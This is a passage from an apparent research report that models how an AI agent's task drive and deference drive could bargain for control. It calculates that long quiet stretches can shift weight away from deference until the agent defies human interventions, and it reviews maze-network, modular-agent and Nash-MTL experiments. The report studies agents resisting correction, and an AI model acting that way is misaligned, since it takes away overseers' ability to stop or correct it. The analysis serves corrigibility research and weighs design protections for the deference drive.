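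Economists had already studied the same mechanism in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in Pareto-optimal allocations among consumers with different beliefs, only discount factors and beliefs determine who keeps a share in the long run. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, add that attitudes to risk make no difference in the economies where this result holds. They also explain the result as a bet, in which each trader willingly gives up consumption in futures they consider impossible in return for more in futures they consider possible. If only one trader has correct beliefs, only that trader still has a claim to consumption in the future that occurs.

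A drive can gain weight even if its predictions are inaccurate, as long as the other drives' predictions are worse. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture, simulates two traders who start with equal weight. In one version, each trader's belief is half right because the real process draws from the two beliefs at random. After 100 periods, the trader whose belief was closer to the truth had 92 per cent of the consumption on average. The lecture also shows that, as with the hidden coin, a trader's changing weight equals the probability that a Bayesian observer would assign to that trader's belief.

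Critch doesn't recommend the rule as a fair way to share control. In an interview with Filan (2020), he said a Pareto-optimal policy makes it more likely that both parties will prefer the deal to their fallbacks, but it also rewards whoever began with more accurate beliefs. He worried that people might agree to such a system because it looked excellent according to their own beliefs, then lose badly because those beliefs were wrong. The theorem also doesn't set the starting weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them.

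### An agent on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the rule. It moves north, south, east or west on a grid representing a frozen lake, with two kinds of goal square. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, giving each move a 20 per cent chance of ending on the wrong neighbouring square.

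The agent always knows where it is, but it doesn't know which party is right about the ice, so its plan has to cover every possible balance of belief between the two. Desai and colleagues computed the plan with a standard approximation method, using 331 sample points for the agent's beliefs.

In the first run, the ice was not slippery, and the agent set off towards goal 2. The first party was certain that each move would work, while the second gave it a probability of 0.8, so each successful move multiplied the first party's weight relative to the second's by 1.25. After eight such moves that relative weight had risen about sixfold (own arithmetic), and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. Nothing had happened on the way that either party valued for its own sake.

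On slippery ice, the agent's first move went wrong. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once, and the agent headed for goal 2. A weight of zero can't recover, because every later update multiplies it. The same would happen with drives. If T assigned zero probability to human intervention, a single intervention would put the agent under D's control for the rest of the run. If D assigned probability 1 to people checking every episode, it would lose all its weight in the first episode without a check.

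Desai and colleagues also asked whether the losing party would want to abandon the arrangement. At each step they ran 100 simulations of the world the losing party believed in, to estimate how much reward that party still expected. When the ice was not slippery, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned at the ninth frame, and then fell sharply. The second party had some reason for optimism until then, because by its own beliefs eight clean moves in a row had a 17 per cent chance (own arithmetic), and a slip at any point would have given it full control. When the ice was slippery, the first party's expectations collapsed as soon as its weight reached zero.

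The experiment shows how a Pareto-optimal policy behaves, but it is not evidence that training produces one. One reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent doesn't learn from rewards. It receives both parties' models in advance and calculates a plan from them. Reviewers also pointed out that the grid was very small, and that in practice it would be hard to learn the parties' beliefs in enough detail to apply the rule.

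### What quiet episodes do to the deference drive

Now suppose that D predicts that people will intervene in 10 per cent of episodes, while T predicts 1 per cent. Both estimates stay fixed, and nothing the agent does affects when people intervene.

D gives a quiet episode a probability of 0.90, and T gives it 0.99. Each quiet episode therefore divides D's weight relative to T's by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each intervention multiplies it by 0.10/0.01 = 10. About 24 quiet episodes cancel one intervention, so over a long run D gains weight relative to T only if people intervene in more than about 4 per cent of episodes (own arithmetic).

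The break-even rate is much closer to T's estimate than to D's. If people actually intervened in 5 per cent of episodes, T's estimate would be off by 4 percentage points and D's by 5, yet D's relative weight would grow by about 2.5 per cent an episode (own arithmetic). The relevant distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which QuantEcon uses to determine which trader wins. It measures how much worse predictions based on a belief are, on average, than predictions based on the true probabilities. By this measure, underestimating the probability of a rare event can be a worse error than overestimating it by slightly more, because the underestimate makes each occurrence much more surprising.

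In the standing example, one episode in 100 is a conflict, exactly the rate T predicts. The 99 quiet episodes and the one intervention together reduce D's relative weight to about 1/1,250 of its starting value (own arithmetic).

Both drives would still accept this arrangement at the outset, because each expects to gain from the other's error, as Alice and Bob did. Over a long run, D expects its relative weight to grow by about 16 per cent an episode, while T expects D's relative weight to shrink by about 7 per cent (own arithmetic).

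How long D can outweigh T depends on their starting weights. Suppose D starts with 99 times T's weight, as in the earlier Nash bargain with equal power, although drives with different beliefs might settle on another ratio. Suppose also that the drives conflict over an intervention, each with 1 at stake, and that complying doesn't affect later episodes. The agent then complies if D's weight is greater than T's when it decides.

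The table gives D's weight divided by T's when the first intervention arrives after different numbers of quiet episodes (own arithmetic).

| Quiet episodes before the first intervention | D's relative weight just before it | D's relative weight after observing it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 990 | Complies |
| 24 | 10.1 | 101 | Complies |
| 48 | 1.02 | 10.2 | Complies |
| 72 | 0.104 | 1.04 | Complies |
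| 73 | 0.094 | 0.94 | Defies |
| 99 | 0.008 | 0.08 | Defies |

The agent complies with the first intervention if at most 72 quiet episodes came before it. If the single conflict in the example were equally likely to occur at any point in the run, the agent would comply in 73 per cent of cases. With fixed weights in the same ratio, it would always comply (own arithmetic).

When the task stake is larger, the agent stops complying sooner. If the job the engineer wanted to stop were worth 50 to T, the agent would comply only after 31 or fewer quiet episodes (this report's calculation). A shutdown order would need a separate calculation, because T would also lose the rest of the run.

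D could also gain too much weight. If people intervened in both of the first two episodes, D's relative weight would rise to 9,900. The agent pauses even in routine episodes when that weight is above 1,000, so it would pause in each of the next 24 quiet episodes before the weight fell below that level (own arithmetic). Testers who corrected an agent several times at the start might see it checking in constantly and conclude that it was deferential by nature, when the same agent could be ignoring corrections after a few uneventful weeks.

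The discount factors in Blume and Easley's result could slow D's decline. If T valued later episodes less than earlier ones and D valued them all alike, T's influence on the agent's behaviour would also weaken over time. But T would have to value each episode at 10/11 of the one before to cancel the effect of the quiet episodes. T would then value an episode 24 steps ahead about a tenth as much as the present one (own arithmetic).

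### Why the intervention counts in D's favour

With the weights from just before the intervention, the agent would comply only after 48 or fewer quiet episodes. The intervention itself raises this limit by 24, because the agent observes it before deciding how to respond, and the P factors in the recursion cover every observation up to and including the latest one. D gave the intervention ten times the probability that T did, so D's weight relative to T's rises tenfold before the agent acts.

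Being corrected makes an agent more willing to accept the correction because of the terms its drives would agree to at the start. For example, T gives a 1 per cent chance that people will intervene in the first episode, so promising to comply if they do lowers T's expected utility by only 0.01. D gives a 10 per cent chance, so the same promise raises D's expected utility by 0.1. T will accept little in return for the promise because it doubts that it will have to comply. If the agent ignored the intervention when it set the weights, it would miss some of these trades, and its policy would not be Pareto optimal.

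The same reasoning explains why D gives up its claim on late interventions. A run of 73 quiet episodes has a probability of about 1 in 2,200 under D's beliefs and 48 per cent under T's (own arithmetic). D therefore concedes a case that it considers almost impossible and T considers quite likely, in exchange for a stronger position in the early episodes, when D expects the first intervention.

Given its beliefs, D would have little reason to renegotiate the deal until it had lost almost all its influence. After 60 quiet episodes, its relative weight has fallen from 99 to 0.33, but the agent would still comply with the next intervention if it came within 13 episodes. D puts the chance of that at 75 per cent (own arithmetic).

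An intervention raises D's weight even if the agent defies it, because the weights depend on what the agent observes, not on what it does. If the first intervention comes after 80 quiet episodes, D's relative weight rises to 0.48 and the agent defies the human. If the engineer intervenes again in the next episode, the weight rises to 4.8 and the agent complies (own arithmetic). The agent complies the second time only because it has revised its weights, though an observer might think the second order was firmer or better explained.

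These figures assume that D never revises its estimate of the intervention rate, but the theorem also allows drives that learn. Suppose D's estimate starts at 10 per cent, as if based on one intervention in ten episodes, and T's starts at 1 per cent, as if based on one in a hundred. Both update their estimates as the run goes on. The probability D assigns to a quiet episode rises from 9/10 to 10/11, then to 11/12 and so on, and the gap between the two drives' predictions closes. After 99 quiet episodes, D's relative weight has fallen from 99 only to 16.5. An intervention at that point multiplies it by 1.8, to about 30, and the agent complies. However long the quiet lasted, D's relative weight would never drop below 9 (own arithmetic).

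A deference drive that began with the wrong estimate would therefore lose some weight while it learned, but it could still win the conflict. Episodes in which nobody intervenes would reduce its weight to almost nothing only if it kept predicting that people would step in.

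## Whether the prediction result holds for drives inside one network

Critch's theorem concerns parties who have their own beliefs and agree on a policy before the first observation. People who build a machine together might meet those conditions. But two drives in one network may share all their beliefs and may never agree on a policy. In that case, D would not lose any weight because of a quiet stretch.

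### One world model or several

An agent's world model represents how its surroundings work and what is likely to happen next. If T and D use the same world model, they assign the same probability to every observation, so their relative weight never changes. If D started with 99 times T's weight, it would still have 99 times T's weight after 99 quiet episodes. When D had a private estimate of 10 per cent, its weight fell to 0.008 times T's.

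Turner guesses that even the most advanced shards will share a world model, rather than have private ones they could consult in relative isolation from other shards. He did not want readers to picture shards as little people inside the network. He also calls himself fairly ignorant about how advanced shards would work. One reason to agree with him is that a network that has learned when engineers tend to step in would gain little from storing that knowledge twice.

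Human psychology offers some support for the other side. People in a bad mood recall bad events more easily, and moods affect which drives are active. If people judge an option by recalling their experiences of it, drives that are active in different moods will draw on different memories and lead to different predictions. Something similar could happen in a network if D is active mostly in the kinds of situations that people supervised during training, and its predictions depend on what the network learned in them.

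Ngo's picture gives subagents more separate beliefs. The subagents he considers most likely to understand their situation are high-level ones, such as those that correspond to broad worldviews, and a worldview includes beliefs as well as goals. *Meta-rationality and frames* describes a mind as a collection of frames that apply in different contexts, with consistency mattering much more within a frame than between frames. Its main example is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that divides its money among worldviews centred on animal welfare, climate change or AI risk without first merging them. But a drive to stop when told to is much narrower than a worldview. A network might well hold two incompatible pictures of the economy and still have only one estimate of how often engineers send messages. A worldview may also include no probabilities for most of what the agent observes,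 whereas Critch's rule requires one from every party for every observation.

The drives could also share only some of their beliefs. Suppose D takes four fifths of its estimate from a shared model that predicts interventions in 1 per cent of episodes, and one fifth from a private estimate of 10 per cent. It then expects interventions in 2.8 per cent of episodes. After 99 quiet episodes, its relative weight has fallen from 99 to 16. An intervention then raises it to 45, and the agent complies (own arithmetic). In a run of this length, D would lose the conflict because of quiet episodes only if the drives had largely separate beliefs.

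### Agreement without a contract

Critch also assumes that the parties have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other does, and so on. He calls this assumption critical because people usually change their beliefs while they bargain. If Alice learns that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she will want his information and may give up some weight to get it. The theorem covers only the disagreement that remains after such exchanges.

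Two drives inside one network might differ little in their beliefs. In his interview with Critch, Filan raised Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two reasoners must hold equal beliefs if they start from the same prior (the same probabilities before any evidence) and have common knowledge of their present beliefs. Critch replied that people rarely meet either condition. Genes and culture give them different priors, and two people who seem to disagree about whether a loss of privacy causes distress may mean different things by "distress".

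Drives formed in one training run are much closer to having a common prior. Suppose D's estimate rests on 10 interventions in 100 episodes and T's on 9 interventions in 900 other episodes of the same kind. If each also had the other's evidence, both would estimate 19 in 1,000, or 1.9 per cent, and the weights would stop moving (own arithmetic). The more drives know about each other, the less likely they are to keep the separate beliefs that make the weights shift, so it is hard for them to satisfy Critch's premises and still disagree.

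Training selects a policy, as the negotiation does in the theorem, but it scores policies by what actually happens, while the parties in the theorem judge them by what they expect. In the cake example, Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an even split because each expects 27 from it. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet gives them 30 in total and the split gives them 40 (own arithmetic). A training process that scored the robot on their combined satisfaction would select the split. In the same way, if developers score an agent on a fixed mixture of task success and deference, training favours whatever does best at the actual rate of interventions, and the agent gains nothing from settling bets between its drives.

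The rule also requires memory, because it multiplies probabilities over the agent's whole history. An agent that starts each job with a blank record, and whose parameters no longer change, can't tell its eighth quiet episode from its eightieth. Weight could still shift within a long job, or across jobs if the agent keeps notes or its developers keep training it.

Another gap is that the parties in Critch's framework revise their beliefs only when they observe something. People and computers also change their minds by thinking, and Critch told Filan that the framework doesn't handle this well. A drive's estimate of interventions might fall in the middle of a run through further reasoning, without any new observation, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

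### Other routes to the same shift

If the drives in effect bet their influence on their predictions, influence could move towards the better predictor without any agreement between them. Blume and Easley (2006) describe such a market in *The Market Organism*, a draft they call very incomplete. At each date, either A or B occurs, and traders can buy claims that pay out on one or the other. The traders value wealth logarithmically and all save the same fraction of it. Each divides those savings between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities they assign to A and B. When A occurs, the ratio of any two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to A. This is Critch's formula, although each trader considers only their own portfolio.

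With other attitudes to risk, the long-run outcome depends on what Blume and Easley call a survival index, which is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. If several traders tie for the highest, prices never settle on one trader's beliefs. If D and T had equal discount factors, they would tie if people intervened in almost exactly 4 per cent of episodes, and control would then keep passing between them (own arithmetic).

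These results depend on a complete market, in which traders can bet on everything they disagree about. Blume and Easley show that in an incomplete market, attitudes to risk can also affect who survives, and the market may then select the wrong trader. In one of their examples, an excessively optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. According to *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013), a market is complete if it has one fewer independent security than there are possible outcomes. People either intervene or they don't, so one repeated bet on this would be enough for drives T and D, if they disagree about nothing else.

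*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) finds that markets also don't favour accurate beliefs if new participants keep entering and the process they are learning about is quasi-non-ergodic. Roughly, this means that even a long stretch of the process can be a poor guide to its long-run frequencies. Training might resemble this case if it kept forming new drives while developers changed how often they intervened.

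Gamblers can produce the shift too. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies bettors who follow the Kelly rule, which is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of that wealth. If bettor i gives an event probability p_i and the market's odds imply p_m, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p_i/p_m if the event occurs and by (1 − p_i)/(1 − p_m) if it doesn't. The market's probability is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

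Suppose D and T began with equal influence and bet on interventions in this way. The odds would imply a 5.5 per cent chance of an intervention. D would stake 4.8 per cent of its influence on an intervention, and T would stake 82 per cent of its own against one. D would then hold 47.6 per cent of the total influence after a quiet episode, or 90.9 per cent after an intervention (own arithmetic). D's weight relative to T would be divided by 1.1 in the first case and multiplied by 10 in the second, as under Critch's rule. But the match depends on how the drives bet. If D maximised its expected winnings instead, it would stake all its influence on an intervention in the first episode and have none left if that episode were quiet.

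Machine learning has its own version in the multiplicative-weights method, by which a program combines several forecasters. After each outcome the program multiplies every forecaster's weight by a number that is larger the better the forecast was. If that number is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, and the program rescales the weights to add up to 1, the method is Bayes' rule again. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure a forecaster's loss by adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. They prove that the combined forecast's loss exceeds that of any forecaster i by at most

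ln(1/w_i),

where w_i is the share of the weight that forecaster started with. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chooses. If T's forecasts started with only 1 per cent of the weight, the combined forecast would never fall more than 4.6 behind them, however long the run (own arithmetic).

That is a good reason for a network trained on prediction to reweight its internal forecasts in some such way, but it applies only to forecasts. A trader's wealth both affects the market's prediction and buys consumption, so prediction and reward move together. A network could use T's forecast of when engineers will step in while D still determines what the network does when they arrive. D would lose control only if the network used the same internal weights for forecasting and for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning gives even less reason to expect a link between a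 drive's accuracy and its control over actions, since it strengthens tendencies whose actions scored well. If obeying stop orders earned high scores, D would gain strength in training even if it predicted those orders badly.

Lower compliance after quiet weeks would not settle whether the prediction result holds inside one network, either. Critch's rule multiplies D's starting weight by a probability and a utility, so a change in the utility can have the same effect as a change in the probability. Suppose D shares T's estimate of 1 per cent and keeps 99 times T's weight, but values compliance at 10 if the first intervention comes at once and at only 0.0105 if it comes after 72 quiet episodes. The agent then responds to a first intervention exactly as it would if D had a private estimate of 10 per cent and valued every act of compliance at 1 (own arithmetic). To distinguish these cases, researchers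 would have to find out whether the network contains one forecast of interventions or two.

### Unanimity for contradictory reasons

Even if drives could make the agreement in Critch's theorem, a designer might not want them to. The usual case for Pareto optimality is that nobody should block a change that everyone prefers. Mongin disputes this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). In his view, a shared preference doesn't by itself give an outside observer any reason to endorse it. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and if those conflict, Mongin calls the agreement spurious unanimity and gives it no weight.

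Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many new goods and techniques that the country's traditional way of life, which they dislike, will disappear. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to carry too little traffic to change it, but enough to add some convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. He also shows that, under the standard axioms of expected utility, any two people with opposed tastes and even slightly different probabilities will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

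*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83 per cent. Each puts it at 85 per cent or more. If both believed the chances were even, each would expect a payoff of −2 and neither would fight (own arithmetic). Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that the duel is wrong.

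The trade between T and D, in which D gives up late compliance in return for early compliance, resembles the duel. When each drive has 1 at stake, every act of compliance moves one unit from T to D. On any single estimate of the intervention rate, a gain for one is a loss for the other, so both can expect to gain from the trade only if at least one of them is wrong about the rate. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* proposes a test that would reject this trade. The test counts a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and would still have reason to prefer it if they all shared some single belief.

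Mongin also reports an impossibility theorem about an observer with one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the observer follows the Pareto principle for people who differ in both beliefs and tastes, the observer must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under the stronger version of the principle, no such observer can exist. Critch's agent avoids this result because the imaginary coin in his proof links whose values count to who is right about the world. To keep those two questions separate, a designer has to weaken the Pareto principle.

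Critch told Filan that his result is "not normative". A party with inaccurate beliefs loses a small bet at every time step, and its influence keeps shrinking. Critch used the podcast they were recording as an example of one such bet. If the recording service secretly ignored privacy and only Filan knew, Critch might agree to the interview because of his false belief and regret it later. He would therefore require such agreements to be fair. He would also like the parties to share information, which can improve their beliefs, but he would leave their preferences alone.

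Filan objected that some institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market, seem stable and useful, and that people who know little about individual companies can protect themselves with an index fund. Critch answered that people have revolted against the stock market too, and that it gives a lot of resources to those who predict it best.

His concern for fairness is about people, and it isn't obvious that anyone owes fairness to a drive. But people depend on D when they correct an agent, and an engineer's order is just as worth obeying if D had expected more orders than came. None of these objections would prevent the shift, however. The gentlemen still fight, and drives able to strike Critch's bargain would still want it.

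### What it costs to shield the deference drive

Suppose T and D have equal weights and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to comply with the first intervention in a run of 100 episodes. The expected gain to D is 0.50 by D's estimate, and the expected loss to T is 0.32 by T's. If the agent instead complied only when the first intervention came within ten episodes, D's expected gain would rise to 0.65 and T's expected loss would fall to 0.10 by these same estimates. But if T's estimate is correct, the agent would comply with about 15 per cent of first interventions instead of half (own arithmetic). A designer who shields D gives up this apparent gain to both drives but preserves people's chance of being obeyed.

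A single set of beliefs protects the drives' weights most thoroughly from the prediction result. Gilboa and colleagues show that if the Pareto condition applies only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on, the group's beliefs must be a weighted combination of its members' beliefs, and its utility function a weighted combination of theirs. The utility weights don't depend on who predicted well. For T and D, this would mean one estimate of interventions, probably between 1 and 10 per cent, and a constant weight for each drive. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier result in which a group may hold a set of probabilities instead of a single estimate, as long as each is a weighted combination of individual ones.

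Averaging can go badly wrong when the parties have seen different evidence. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. If one ball in ten is white, someone who drew a white ball answers 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both give that answer, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even, yet the average of their answers is 10 per cent (own arithmetic). *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) warns that the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues still allows agreements that rest on such differences in private information. Pooling the drives' evidence would be safer than averaging their conclusions.

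A drive could also keep its own beliefs but bet less on them, as some gamblers do by staking only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on a mixture of one's own belief and the market's. In their simulation of 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth remained much more evenly spread after 150 rounds than it would have under Bayes' rule. If T and D did the same, D's relative weight would fall from 99 only to about 14 after 99 quiet episodes (own arithmetic). It would also recover more slowly, since an intervention at that point would raise it by less than a quarter rather than tenfold (own arithmetic). A drive that accepted the market's probability outright would place no bets and keep its share, much as Filan's investor does with an index fund.

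Ruling out probabilities of zero is a minor restriction that gives a drive little protection. Blume and Easley assume from the start that no trader assigns zero probability to something that can happen, since a trader who did would not survive. Suppose D is certain that people will check every episode, and a designer makes it allow a 1 per cent chance that they won't. If T still puts the chance of a check at 1 per cent, D's weight relative to T's falls from 99 to 1 after one quiet episode and to 0.01 after two (own arithmetic). D can now recover, but it has still lost the conflict for the time being. In Pareto terms, the minimum probability stops D from trading away its claims in quiet episodes for almost nothing, as it would if it thought such episodes impossible.

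In theory, fixing the weights while the drives keep different beliefs protects D completely. In the cake example, fixing the weights means Alice and Bob each expect 20 instead of 27. When D's fixed weight is high enough for the agent to comply every time, D has almost nothing to gain from a bet, so T bears nearly all of the expected loss.

But under fixed weights, T and D would each expect to gain by bringing back the shifting weights, and if they could negotiate, D might help to remove its own protection. Shared beliefs would remove that motive, because there would be no difference between the drives' estimates to bet on.

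## What trained systems show about competing drives

The models so far assume that an agent contains drives and describe how those drives would share control. Researchers have studied parts of this in experiments. One group found two competing goals inside an ordinary trained network, another built agents out of separate drives, and a third used Nash's rule to train a network. None of these systems had a drive to defer to people.

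### Two goals in one network

The clearest evidence that one network can hold several drives comes from a maze game. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, supervised the work. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner.

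Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model that used only three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent. The straight-line distance from the splitting point to the cheese helped to predict the outcome even after accounting for the length of the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that being near the cheese activates the goal of reaching it.

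The researchers also looked inside the network, which computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a high value often sent the network to a spot the researchers had picked. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any such edit, so other parts of the network probably track it too.

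The maze network is good evidence of drives and of competition between them, but not of bargaining. It is also unclear whether the network adds up its goals with adjustable weights. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's internal numbers changed when they put cheese in a maze. Subtracting that change made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it again had no effect. A similar edit for the corner strengthened that goal when added but had no effect when subtracted. An adjustable weight should work in both directions, although the edits may have reached a limit.

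During training, the cheese was always near the corner, so the network's two goals rarely conflicted, and the balance between them that appeared later was an accident. An agent that seldom received stop orders during valuable work could likewise acquire T and D with a balance that nobody had chosen.

### Separate learners that add up their values

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built four drives into a simulated agent that moved around a grid containing four resources. The agent had to keep four internal levels, comparable to an animal's food and water, near a target of 5. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 a step. One version of the agent had a single network that learned from a combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one level. Both versions had about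 1.09 million parameters in total. Each of the four networks scored every possible move, and the agent normally took the move with the highest total score.

The single network did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start. The four networks needed almost no random moves to match or beat the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that whichever drive controls the agent exposes the others to places they would not have led it to. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, they fixed one level at 20, a value the agent had never encountered. The single network then lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the four networks kept them steady. A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that agents built from subagents also coped well with changing environments and with a growing number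 of needs.

The drives in these agents compete but don't bargain. Their scores are added with fixed, equal weights, and no drive has a fallback or gives anything up in exchange. A neglected drive still gains influence, because its reward depends on the squared distance from its target. With a target of 5, raising a level from 0.5 to 1.5 earns 8, while raising it from 4 to 5 earns 1 (own arithmetic). Nash bargaining likewise favours a drive that has gained little.

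A designer could copy this for D by making its need for correction grow during quiet periods, but the agent might then start to provoke corrections, like the agent in *Corrigibility* whose utility for shutting down is too high. The experiment also doesn't show whether a drive keeps its influence through a long period with nothing at stake. The drive for the fixed level earned no reward after the level was fixed, but Dulberg and colleagues never released the level to see whether that drive could still compete.

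### Bargaining over training steps

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) applies Nash's rule to training one network on several tasks at once. Each task's gradient gives the direction in which changing the network's parameters would affect performance on that task fastest, and the gradient's length shows how fast. Training usually adds the gradients together, so a task with a very long gradient can dominate the rest.

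The Nash-MTL method treats the tasks as parties that bargain over each parameter update. They can agree on any update v up to a fixed length. Task i's utility is g_i · v, where g_i is the task's gradient, and it measures how much the update improves that task. If the tasks don't agree, the parameters stay as they are, so each task's fallback utility is 0.

The Nash rule maximises the product of these utilities, or equally the sum of their logarithms. At the best update, that sum must increase fastest in the direction of v itself. Otherwise the parties could turn v slightly, keep its length and do better. It follows that v is a weighted sum of the gradients, v = α_1g_1 + … + α_Kg_K, with weights that satisfy

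α_i = 1 / (g_i · v).

Navon and colleagues write this as GᵀGα = 1/α, where G is the matrix whose columns are the gradients. Each task's weight is one divided by its gain, as in the earlier formula for the weights a Nash bargain implies. If the other tasks' gradients oppose task i's, task i's gain shrinks and its weight rises to compensate.

If the gradients are at right angles, the other tasks neither help nor hurt task i. Then g_i · v equals α_i times the squared length of g_i, so α_i is 1 divided by the length of g_i. Each task therefore contributes a step of length 1, whatever the length of its gradient. Suppose T's gradient is at right angles to D's and 100 times as long. If training adds the two gradients, D gets only 1 per cent of the improvement it would get from an update of the same length made for D alone. Under Nash-MTL, T and D each get 71 per cent (own arithmetic).

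In 2022 Nash-MTL compared well with rival methods. In a test of predicting 11 properties of molecules, networks trained on all 11 did worse than separate networks under every method. The average loss of performance was 178 per cent when training added up the errors and 62 per cent with Nash-MTL. A much simpler method, which only removed the effect of each task's scale, reduced the loss to 78 per cent, achieving 86 per cent of Nash-MTL's improvement (own arithmetic). In a test with ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a basic shared network and 90 per cent for ten separate networks.

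*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies Nash bargaining to networks made up of specialised parts, called experts, and treats the experts as the bargaining parties when merging them. It does not repeat the 2022 tests.

In Nash-MTL, the bargaining happens in a training algorithm that people wrote. The finished network doesn't bargain and need not contain a separate drive for each task. But the method shows what could happen if developers bargained on behalf of the deference drive during training.

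Training computes each update from a batch of episodes. If a batch contains no corrections and D's objective doesn't depend on routine work, D's gradient is 0. No update can then benefit D, the product is 0 for every possible update, and the formula for D's weight divides by zero. The convergence proof doesn't help, because it counts any point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero as a possible end of training, and a zero gradient for D meets that condition with all the weight on D.

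Developers would need a rule for such batches. They could skip them, but the agent would then learn little from routine work. They could also leave D out and base the update on T alone, which might gradually undo D's gains from other batches. How often D was included would then depend on batch size. If one episode in 100 involves a correction, D would be included in 28 per cent of updates with batches of 32 episodes and in 99 per cent with batches of 500 (own arithmetic). This is the same scope problem as in whole-run bargaining, except that here developers set the scope themselves.

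A tiny stake in routine pauses could instead let D block all learning from a routine batch. If D's gradient pointed exactly against T's, no update would benefit both, and the fallback would leave the parameters unchanged, even if a pause were worth only a billionth of a unit to D. Gradients in a large network are rarely exactly opposed, but Nash-MTL would still scale up D's tiny gradient, along with any noise in it, to the same length as T's.

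### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory meant for language models. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and they likewise describe each subagent as a probability distribution P_i over outcomes. A subagent's utility from an outcome o is log P_i(o), so it prefers outcomes to which it assigns higher probability. They chose this utility because language models are trained using the logarithm of the probability they assign to the actual text.

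The whole agent's distribution is the logarithmic pool,

P(o) ∝ P_1(o)^β_1 × … × P_n(o)^β_n,

where the weights β_i add up to 1. Multiplying the powers amounts to adding the subagents' utilities with fixed weights and then turning the result back into probabilities. Although the formula looks like the asymmetric Nash product, it contains no fallback.

The pooled behaviour depends on each subagent's weight and on how extreme its probabilities are. If D gives compliance a probability of 0.9, T gives it 0.1, and their weights are equal, the agent complies half the time. If T instead gives compliance a probability of 0.01, the agent complies 23 per cent of the time at the same weights (own arithmetic). A low compliance rate could therefore mean that D has a small weight or that T gives compliance a very low probability.

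Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent benefits from the pool. A subagent benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. This is a demanding comparison because each subagent's alternative is to control the agent alone. Lee and colleagues prove that two subagents with different distributions can't both benefit when there are only two outcomes, but that all subagents can benefit when there are three or more.

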